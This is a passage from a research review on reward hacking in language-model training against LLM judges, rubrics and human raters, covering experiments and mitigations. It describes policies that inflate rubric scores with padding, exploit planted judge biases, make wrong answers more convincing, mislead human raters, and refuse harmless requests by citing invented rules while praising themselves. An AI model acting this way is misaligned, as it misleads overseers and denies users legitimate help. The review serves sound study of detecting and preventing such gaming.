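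A policy that learns to meet the criteria should therefore move towards its own rubric-guided answers, while one that learns to earn credit in other ways need not. In both runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking or widened again midway through training, while with the strong judge it kept shrinking to the end. The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs.

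Two quantities that both rise during training will usually correlate, so the location of the peak is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the proxy reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint. For the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13%, compared with between 0.45% and 1.81% for stopping at the highest proxy reward. The gap is clearly the better signal, although stopping late lowered the panel's score only slightly.

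Longer answers don't seem to explain the result. In the medical runs, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong judge. If length alone closed the gap, the gap should have closed further with the weak judge, but the opposite happened.

The gap can only detect a failure to learn what is in the rubric. It kept shrinking in the medical run with the strong judge, the run where the researchers examined most closely how far meeting the rubric had diverged from writing good answers.

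### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the final policy, trained with the strong judge, with answers from the starting model on 500 medical prompts. The panel judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, each panel member scored both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The researchers averaged the results over both orders in which the answers were presented.

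In 432 cases, a majority of the panel picked a winner under both methods. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy in 373 of them (86%). Without it, the same three models preferred the starting model in 355 (82%). The two methods agreed on the winner in only 28% of cases. (The paper's text gives slightly different shares, 85.8% for the trained policy with the rubric and 78.4% for the starting model without it.)

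| Average rating without the rubric (1–7) | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics' weighting may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to correctness or the absence of a fault. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

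The trained policy improved on the presence criteria, which carried most of the weight, meeting 42.5% of them, up from 27.6%. Its success rate on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the panel's rating for safety didn't rise. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. For the same prompt, training checkpoints that met more presence criteria tended to give longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) and make more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), so the policy made more errors because it made more claims, while individual claims stayed about as reliable. These are correlations, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether rubrics that put more weight on faults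 would prevent the decline.

The two comparisons in the study separate two causes of reward hacking:

| What the researchers changed | What stayed the same | What a disagreement indicates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The answer and the rubric | The training judge applied a criterion wrongly |
| Whether the judge sees the rubric | The answer and the judge models | The rubric leaves out or underweights something |

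The four runs also show roughly how much each cause contributes. In medicine, the overall rating without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one removed 58% of the loss in medicine and 81% in science. The rubric accounts for roughly the remaining 42% and 19% at most, because the strong judge also makes errors.

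The overall rating, which judges gave without the rubric, ends below its starting point. If it measures true quality, these runs would count as reward hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, but it is uncertain whether it does. The judges were instructed to score conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge with these instructions will be harder on long answers than one with a checklist of facts. No physicians compared the answers, so it is unknown whether people would agree with the rubric.

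A more balanced rubric narrowed the disagreement. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to correctness and the absence of faults. On its prompts, the overall rating given without the rubric fell by only 0.24 points, and the two methods agreed on the winner in 58.5% of cases. More recent papers propose changes to the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random subset of the criteria at each training step.

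### Planted biases and the onset of hacking

Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges whose errors arose naturally, so they couldn't know in advance which errors the policy would exploit or when it would begin. Wang and colleagues built a testbed, CHERRL, in which they create the error themselves by adding a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer has a feature they chose. They measure quality by the judge's score without the bonus, although that judge has biases of its own.

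The researchers tested four features as planted biases: certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing or reassurance, and self-praise. They tested each in one run on HealthBench and one on VerInstruct, a dataset of prompts with detailed instructions. Qwen3.5-27B did all the judging. In the six runs where the policy exploited the bonus, they dated the onset to the first step at which the average score with the bonus exceeded the score without it by a set margin and at least a set share of the highest-scoring answers showed the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

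The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. To explain this spread, Wang and colleagues used an odds ratio to measure whether good answers were more likely than poor ones to show the feature during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. For example, if 10% of good answers and 20% of poor answers praise themselves, the odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the odds ratio is 0.11/0.25 = 0.44. A value below 1 means that the feature is more common in poor answers.

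| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Reassuring phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On both sets of prompts, the policy took longer to start exploiting features that were more typical of poor answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning at first makes such features less common because they come with low scores, while features common in good answers spread along with those answers. The relationship also held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. Six runs can't rule out other explanations, such as differences in how often the untrained policy used each feature.

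If this explanation is right, agreement tests run before training would be least sensitive to the biases that a policy exploits soonest. A bonus that goes mostly to good answers lowers a judge's agreement with people only slightly, because those answers deserved high scores anyway.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which the untrained model produced in 66% of attempts when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the format run, the share of high-scoring answers with the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whatever the size of the bonus, so the difficulty of producing a feature seems to limit how fast it spreads. A more capable policy might therefore exploit such a bias faster.

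Exploitation also affected results on other tests. Training without a planted bias raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with one lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The other two biases raised it slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4.

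On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language-model judge, the scores of some affected models barely declined. The model that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, up from 10.3 before training, while the version trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewarded the model's habits. A developer who checks for reward hacking with a second learned judge could therefore miss it.

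Knowing the onset also let them test automatic detectors. Their detector is a language-model agent that reads training logs of prompts, answers, rubrics and scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and then searches for the step at which the behaviour began. Across the six runs, its best version missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run. General coding agents with the same logs missed by 33 to 70 steps on average. Many of these habits look harmless in a single answer and become suspicious only when they spread. Simpler monitors, which examined a few answers from each sampled checkpoint in isolation, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, even when they could see the scores.

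The planted features are easy to spot, and each run had only one. A policy trained on a natural rubric may learn to exploit several subtle grader errors at once, such as crediting partly met criteria, which would be harder to find in a log.

### Generated rubrics for questions without an answer

A rubric can also reward the wrong answer outright. This risk is growing because developers increasingly use language models to write rubrics. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested model-written rubrics on 169 tasks that have no honest definite answer. Each task consists of a few documents and a question that calls for a conclusion the documents don't support. A separate certificate, which the rubric's author never sees, lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim.

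One task is to give a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients. An honest answer explains that the documents don't support any figure. Claude Sonnet, which wrote the rubric, treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero and gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

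In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents. A second model, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores this answer and a fixed honest answer against the rubric, and Claude Opus 5 checks the first answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the first answer scores at least as high as the honest one and violates the certificate.

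Qin and colleagues tested 11 models as rubric writers. The models' rubrics were exploitable on between 8% (Claude Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of 150 tasks. A harder set contained 45 tasks on which at least two of three reference models had already written exploitable rubrics. Rates on that set ran from 36% to 98%, but because of how the tasks were selected, they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Among three Claude models, the rate varied by type of task. It was 52% to 60% when the evidence was insufficient, 16% to 24% when sources conflicted, and zero when the question rested on a false premise.

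Rubrics written directly from the certificates were not exploitable on any of the 45 hard tasks. This shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks, but the comparison favours these rubrics because the same certificate was used both to write the criteria and to judge whether an answer was honest.

A crude rubric that just rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging was exploitable on 64% of the hard tasks. Seven of the 11 models wrote rubrics that were exploitable more often than that. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can guide an attacker to the exact false claim that earns the points. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the share of exploitable tasks for each of the three models they tried, from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. Only the last reduction was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant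 after correcting for the three comparisons.

The absolute rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificate. On the same 45 rubrics and answers, Claude Opus 5 found violations that counted as exploitation in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76%. One of the benchmark's authors rated 40 other answers without seeing the original checker's verdicts and agreed with that checker on 38. Nobody has yet established which of the three models is most accurate on these 45.

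The attacker in this test reads the rubric and is told to maximise the score, whereas a policy in training normally has neither the rubric nor that instruction. Qin and colleagues therefore ran a small test without an attacker. An ordinary model wrote five answers to each of 18 of the hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the answer that the judge scored highest was selected. In five tasks, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have led to an honest choice. In the other 13, the answer selected using the generated rubric was always honest. Overall, 28% of the selected answers violated the certificate, compared with 44% for a random choice.

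The same kind of rubric can therefore help choose among a few ordinary answers and still be easy for a model to exploit when it tries. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between these conditions, because a policy doesn't see the rubric but can learn from the scores of many thousands of answers. Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy on these rubrics, so how often a trained policy would exploit them is still unknown.

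## When the trained model learns to persuade strong judges and people

The experiments on rubric graders detected reward hacking by comparing the training judge with a reference. That comparison wrongly indicates success if a policy learns to mislead both. Researchers have observed policies learning to mislead strong language-model judges and, in a disputed study, human raters.

### Reasoning judges and a misled reference

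In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these examples. Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned before scoring. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for scoring close to the reference.

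The researchers then used GRPO to train three small policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps. Policies soon exploited the judges that didn't reason, whatever the judge's size. Most of these policies eventually earned the maximum training reward of 9, while their reference scores rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

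Agreement with the reference before training, which the researchers measured by Krippendorff's alpha on 738 examples, did not predict which judges would do this.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference | Reference score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | Stayed low or fell |
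| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 0.893 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, while a judge with lower agreement and less than a third of its size led to high reference scores. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than 0.01 in agreement but led to opposite results.

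Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 of the answers behind one of these successes, from Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all used the same strategy. The policy refused a harmless request, cited an invented rule as the reason, and added text claiming that its answer was good. In one case, it refused to write an essay, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the refusal 9 out of 9. The grading prompt already contained rules against such manipulation. The researchers rewrote it several times to target this pattern, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

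The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another copy of the same model, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. This copy invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so a policy that satisfies one judge won't necessarily fool another.

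Liu and colleagues conclude that a small judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to produce policies that the reference scores highly. A plausible explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the reference also acquires its weaknesses, so an output that exploits one judge also exploits the other. A judge trained only on scores has more errors that the reference does not share and can therefore expose. This would explain the table, but not the success against GPT-4.1, which must share some of the weakness for other reasons. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may resist this strategy. The experiment still shows that an 8-billion-parameter policy can find a weakness in much stronger judges by trial and error. If the researchers had not read the outputs, they could have reported that reasoning judges had solved overoptimisation.

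### Why a judge may reward plausibility

Errors in ordinary answers can be harder to find than an invented rule, which is easy to spot once a person looks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies judges that are given a question and a proposed answer but no reference answer. Such a judge would have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is right. It can instead pass answers that look right because they have tidy steps and a reasonable final number, which many wrong answers also have.

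The risk follows from how a judge's pass rate breaks down. If a is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge passes and f the share of wrong answers that it passes, then

pass rate = a · t + (1 − a) · f

When a policy can't easily improve its accuracy and the judge already passes nearly all its correct answers, the main way to raise the pass rate is to make wrong answers more convincing, which raises f, the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. The pass rate can exceed the accuracy by at most 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong, so policies that are usually wrong have the most room to mislead a judge.

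Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. The required output format suppressed the policy's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, judged them, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

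On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The wrong answers that the judge passed were shorter on average after training than before, so a preference for longer answers does not alone explain the rise. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen.

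The effect depended on how often the policy was wrong. With reasoning on, the policy began at 84% accuracy, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 points. The effect also varied between runs. When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, the pass rate rose significantly without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and didn't rise in the other two.

### Errors shared by the judge and the reference

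A developer who distrusted the training judge might check the result with a judge from another company. Zhou had several other judges score the same answers before and after training. This table shows the overall pass rates a developer would have seen from each judge, calculated from the published rates for one run.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | All answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 72% → 92% |
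| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 54% → 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 81% → 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 65% → 80% |
| Unanimous vote of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% → 55% | 50% → 57% |
| Correct answers | | 21% → 20% |

The model would have appeared to improve under every judge, although it had not. Even the strictest check, a unanimous vote, passed more than half of the wrong answers after training.

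A unanimous vote is a strong safeguard only if the judges make different mistakes. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed 24% of the wrong answers before training (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76) and 47% afterwards. In fact, they passed 44% and 55%. The judges therefore already shared many errors before training, and training then raised each judge's error rate.

With the unanimous vote as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed it rose from 41% to 73%. Accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of that reward, went from passing 56% of wrong answers to passing 85%, so the policy had apparently learned what makes a wrong answer convincing to such judges in general.

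The three-judge panel in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues would also miss any errors that it shared with the training judge.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge that passed 91% of the wrong answers could solve 93% of the problems itself. Zhou therefore tried to make it use this ability in tests on 128 questions. Telling it to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain had little effect, and it still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write its own answer before comparing that with the policy's, it passed 1.2%.

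Under this remedy, a judge that reaches its answer independently and passes only exact matches will pass a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. At 93% accuracy, that can happen at most 7% of the time. The judge passed 71.9% of wrong answers, far above this limit, and Zhou takes this as proof that the proposed answer had influenced the judge's solution. The proof assumes that the judge recomputed the answer as instructed. It may instead have skipped the work, which would explain the failure equally well.

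The remedy also worked during training. Across three runs, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and passed only answers that matched its own, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This kept the policy from gaining reward for wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy barely changed.

These results come from favourable conditions. The judge solved 93% of the problems. The policy solved about 20%, mainly because the output format stopped it from reasoning. A developer training a model on problems near the limit of what any model can solve has no judge that strong. Zhou also used judges to select the best of 16 programs on programming problems. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, having the judge solve the problem first reduced the gap between its pass rate and the true pass rate from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were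 mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also requires a final answer that can be matched exactly, which an essay or a research report doesn't have.

### People misled by trained models

Human raters are the usual fallback when learned judges are in doubt, but they too can approve an answer because it looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward models' accuracy with training results. In the experiment, people judged a model's outputs before and after training on two tasks where the correct verdict was known.

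In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read. One version of the experiment used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another used a general-purpose one trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

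The second task was programming. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward was a good proxy by the usual standard of validation, since it correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The programs' actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

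| | Passage questions, task-specific reward | Passage questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters passed | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

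When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters became less accurate than a coin toss. Carelessness doesn't explain the drop. On the passage questions, raters used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On the programming tasks, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when the program came from the trained model.

The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely more on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it had an error that raters could easily find.

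### The dispute over the human study

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup probably caused much of the effect. The reward models for the passage questions never received the passage, so they couldn't determine whether an answer was right. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. When the critics reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained policy settled on one letter, A or B, which it chose about 98% of the time and then argued for.

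They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and let the policy reason before choosing. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the policy's access from that of the reward model's.

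Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions and presents its setup as standard practice. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how much the original study shows about ordinary training. They reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the prompts were cut short, but did not retrain that model.

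The criticism doesn't invalidate the human measurements. Raters did approve many more wrong outputs after training, and anyone relying on their approval would have wrongly concluded that the policy had improved. But the study can't show how often this happens when the judge has the information it needs. The rerun suggests that, in that case, training may produce correct answers more easily than persuasive wrong ones.

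### Checks that don't share the weakness

A reference score can expose a false gain only if it depends on something the policy's persuasiveness doesn't affect. Correct answers kept out of training meet this condition most clearly. In Zhou's experiments, they revealed a problem that every judge had missed. Wen and colleagues also trained policies to give correct answers instead of convincing ones. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted increased much less than with the original rewards.

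But on the passage questions, the answer-key reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the supporting arguments became unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure. Creative writing and most of the other requests in the experiment by Liu and colleagues have no answer key.

Running a program can show what it does, so a judge doesn't have to rely on how it looks. In Zhou's programming experiment, Qwen3-1.7B selected the best of 16 of its own programs, which increased the gap between the pass rate by its own judgement and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 points. On held-out tests, only 29% of the selected programs were correct, compared with an average of 27%. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could also run code, but their error rate still rose by 14 points. They used only a few simple tests, which resembled the ones the policy had trained on. The benchmark's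 tests averaged 34 per problem, came from people without a time limit, and covered much more. Running the code is therefore most informative when the tests differ from those in the reward and cover more cases.

For longer tasks, the evidence shown to the judge may not show whether the attempt succeeded. *OSReward* (2026) evaluates judges of agents that operate a computer. On one external benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were failed attempts that they passed. The share of failures that they passed rose from 20% to 37% for attempts of more than 16 steps. *OSReward* attributes this rise to the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that a long task is complete. Adding screenshots may not solve this, because accuracy showed no consistent trend as the number varied from 1 to 16. Checking the saved file or the final state of the database would be more direct.

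People have the same difficulty when they see only text. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and tried to tell whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to work. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.13, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses. The study is small and was designed to be difficult. Still, if a text doesn't show what the system did, reading it more carefully won't help, and the rater needs a record of the system's actions.

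More time should help when the evidence is available but long. Groups of three to five people, reading without a time limit, produced the correct answers to the passage questions, so the task was evidently within people's ability. Expertise should help with errors that only a specialist would notice. But Wen and colleagues varied neither the time limit nor the raters' skill, so we can't tell from their study how many of the extra errors more time or expertise would have prevented. The same uncertainty applies to experts who rank replications of research, especially if they read the report without checking the code. To measure these effects, researchers could give novices and experts outputs from before and after training, with known correct verdicts, under several time limits, and compare how much each group's error rate rises after training.

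## Methods that delay or reduce the loss of validity

Choosing a better judge isn't enough if a policy can learn to mislead both strong judges and people. Developers can also limit how far training goes, combine several judges, vary or repair the rubric, collect new labels, look for signs of exploitation, and prevent the policy from accessing the grader. In most tests, these methods slow the decline in quality or make it smaller. The main claim of complete prevention comes from an experiment that used a reward model in place of people.

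### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty and early stopping both keep the policy close to its starting point. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, they had the same effect on quality. In one idealised kind of training, they produce the same policy. Suppose each update multiplies every output's probability by exp(0.1 · r), where r is the output's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the starting policy is π₀, the policy after 100 updates is π₀ · exp(10r) / Z, which is also the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

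Ordinary policy gradient training doesn't work this way, because it changes rare outputs more slowly than common ones. In the earlier example of a graded judge, 20% of outputs were good and scored 0.8, while 0.1% were flawed and scored 1.0. With a penalty of 0.1, the optimal policy produces 96% good outputs, and nearly all the rest are flawed. When the simplest policy gradient method, treating each kind of output as a single option, reaches 96% good outputs, only about 0.05% are flawed and the rest are ordinary bad ones. Stopping there is therefore safer than training to convergence with the penalty. A real network changes many outputs at once, so the example shows only that the result can depend on the training algorithm.

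The experimental evidence is mixed. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues could eliminate the fall only with a penalty strong enough to reduce performance. When they combined several reward models, a penalty of 0.01, one-twentieth as strong, prevented the fall without notably reducing performance. Combining the models without a penalty had not prevented it completely, so the penalty helped, but stopping those runs early might have worked as well.

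In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that policies are hard to compare at the same KL divergence during training, because a run passing through a given divergence may not yet have found the best reward available there. They therefore trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty strength. They regard the KL penalty as a complement to better reward models, since it limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the judge's errors.

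Early stopping needs a reference score to show when quality has peaked. *Rubric Dropout* gives an idea of how much quality it can preserve. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, every 20 steps, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to prompts from a different source. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to grade every rollout. On medical prompts, the model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. On science prompts, it peaked at 67.5% and later averaged 50.4%. Stopping at the peak would have avoided a drop of 3 points in medicine and 17 in science.

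The highest of 30 noisy scores slightly overstates the chosen checkpoint's quality, so the final evaluation should use fresh prompts. A more serious problem is that the reference judge's scores show no peak if the policy misleads that judge too. Mahmoud and colleagues propose an alternative, the self-internalisation gap, that doesn't need a reference judge.

### Ensembles of judges

An ensemble combines the scores of several judges. Averaging them is the simplest method, but one badly mistaken judge can still raise the average. Coste and colleagues tested two more cautious rules:

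minimum: R = min(r₁, …, r_k)

variance penalty: R = mean − λ · variance

The table applies them to four invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, good | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Unusual, excellent | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Flawed, misleads judge A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
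| Flawed, misleads all three | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The mean ranks the answer that misleads judge A above the ordinary good answer. Both cautious rules rank the misleading answer last. The minimum also ranks the excellent answer below the ordinary one, because judge B scores it too low. All three rules give the highest reward to the answer whose flaw misleads every judge.

These rules also require scores on a common scale. Preference data don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores on a given prompt, so one model could score every answer to that prompt 5 points lower than the others. The minimum would then always be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

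Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. With best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation. The final reference score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the five models' scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it.

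Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, each with a different random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy. On summaries, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time.

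Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked best. When these ensembles, built from the largest reward models, selected summaries, an even larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's in 90% of cases. This compares with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. With reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed or reduced the decline in validity but didn't always prevent it. PaLM 2, a judge that was not trained on the same preferences, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

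The ensembles failed when all their members rewarded the same feature. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, while policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models tend to disagree about borderline cases near their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it. The variance in their scores is then small on the outputs where the policy is exploiting them.

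The two studies' designs may explain part of their disagreement. Coste and colleagues used one reward model both to label the training data and to measure quality. If that model preferred long answers, all five judges could learn the same preference, and it wouldn't count as an error in the experiment.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), some researchers share one network between judges and give each its own final layer. Another group found that giving each judge its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to the shared network, worked better against reward hacking. Others average the parameters of several reward models into one. These methods save computation, but they keep the shared pretraining that limited diversity in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Using judges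 from different companies isn't a complete solution either, since Zhou's policy learned to mislead a unanimous panel from three model families.

### Removing criteria at random

Rubric Dropout removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step. The judge still checks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls, but only the remaining criteria count towards the reward. All rollouts for the same prompt share the same subset, because otherwise GRPO would compare answers graded on different criteria. At least three criteria remain at each step, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

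Randomly removing criteria is meant to make any single criterion a less reliable source of reward for the policy. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by a full point on a single criterion, while another beats it by 0.1 on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers gain half a point on average. But the first gains either 0 or 1, while the second usually gains between 0.3 and 0.7. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much noisier reward than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it is the mechanism.

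The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

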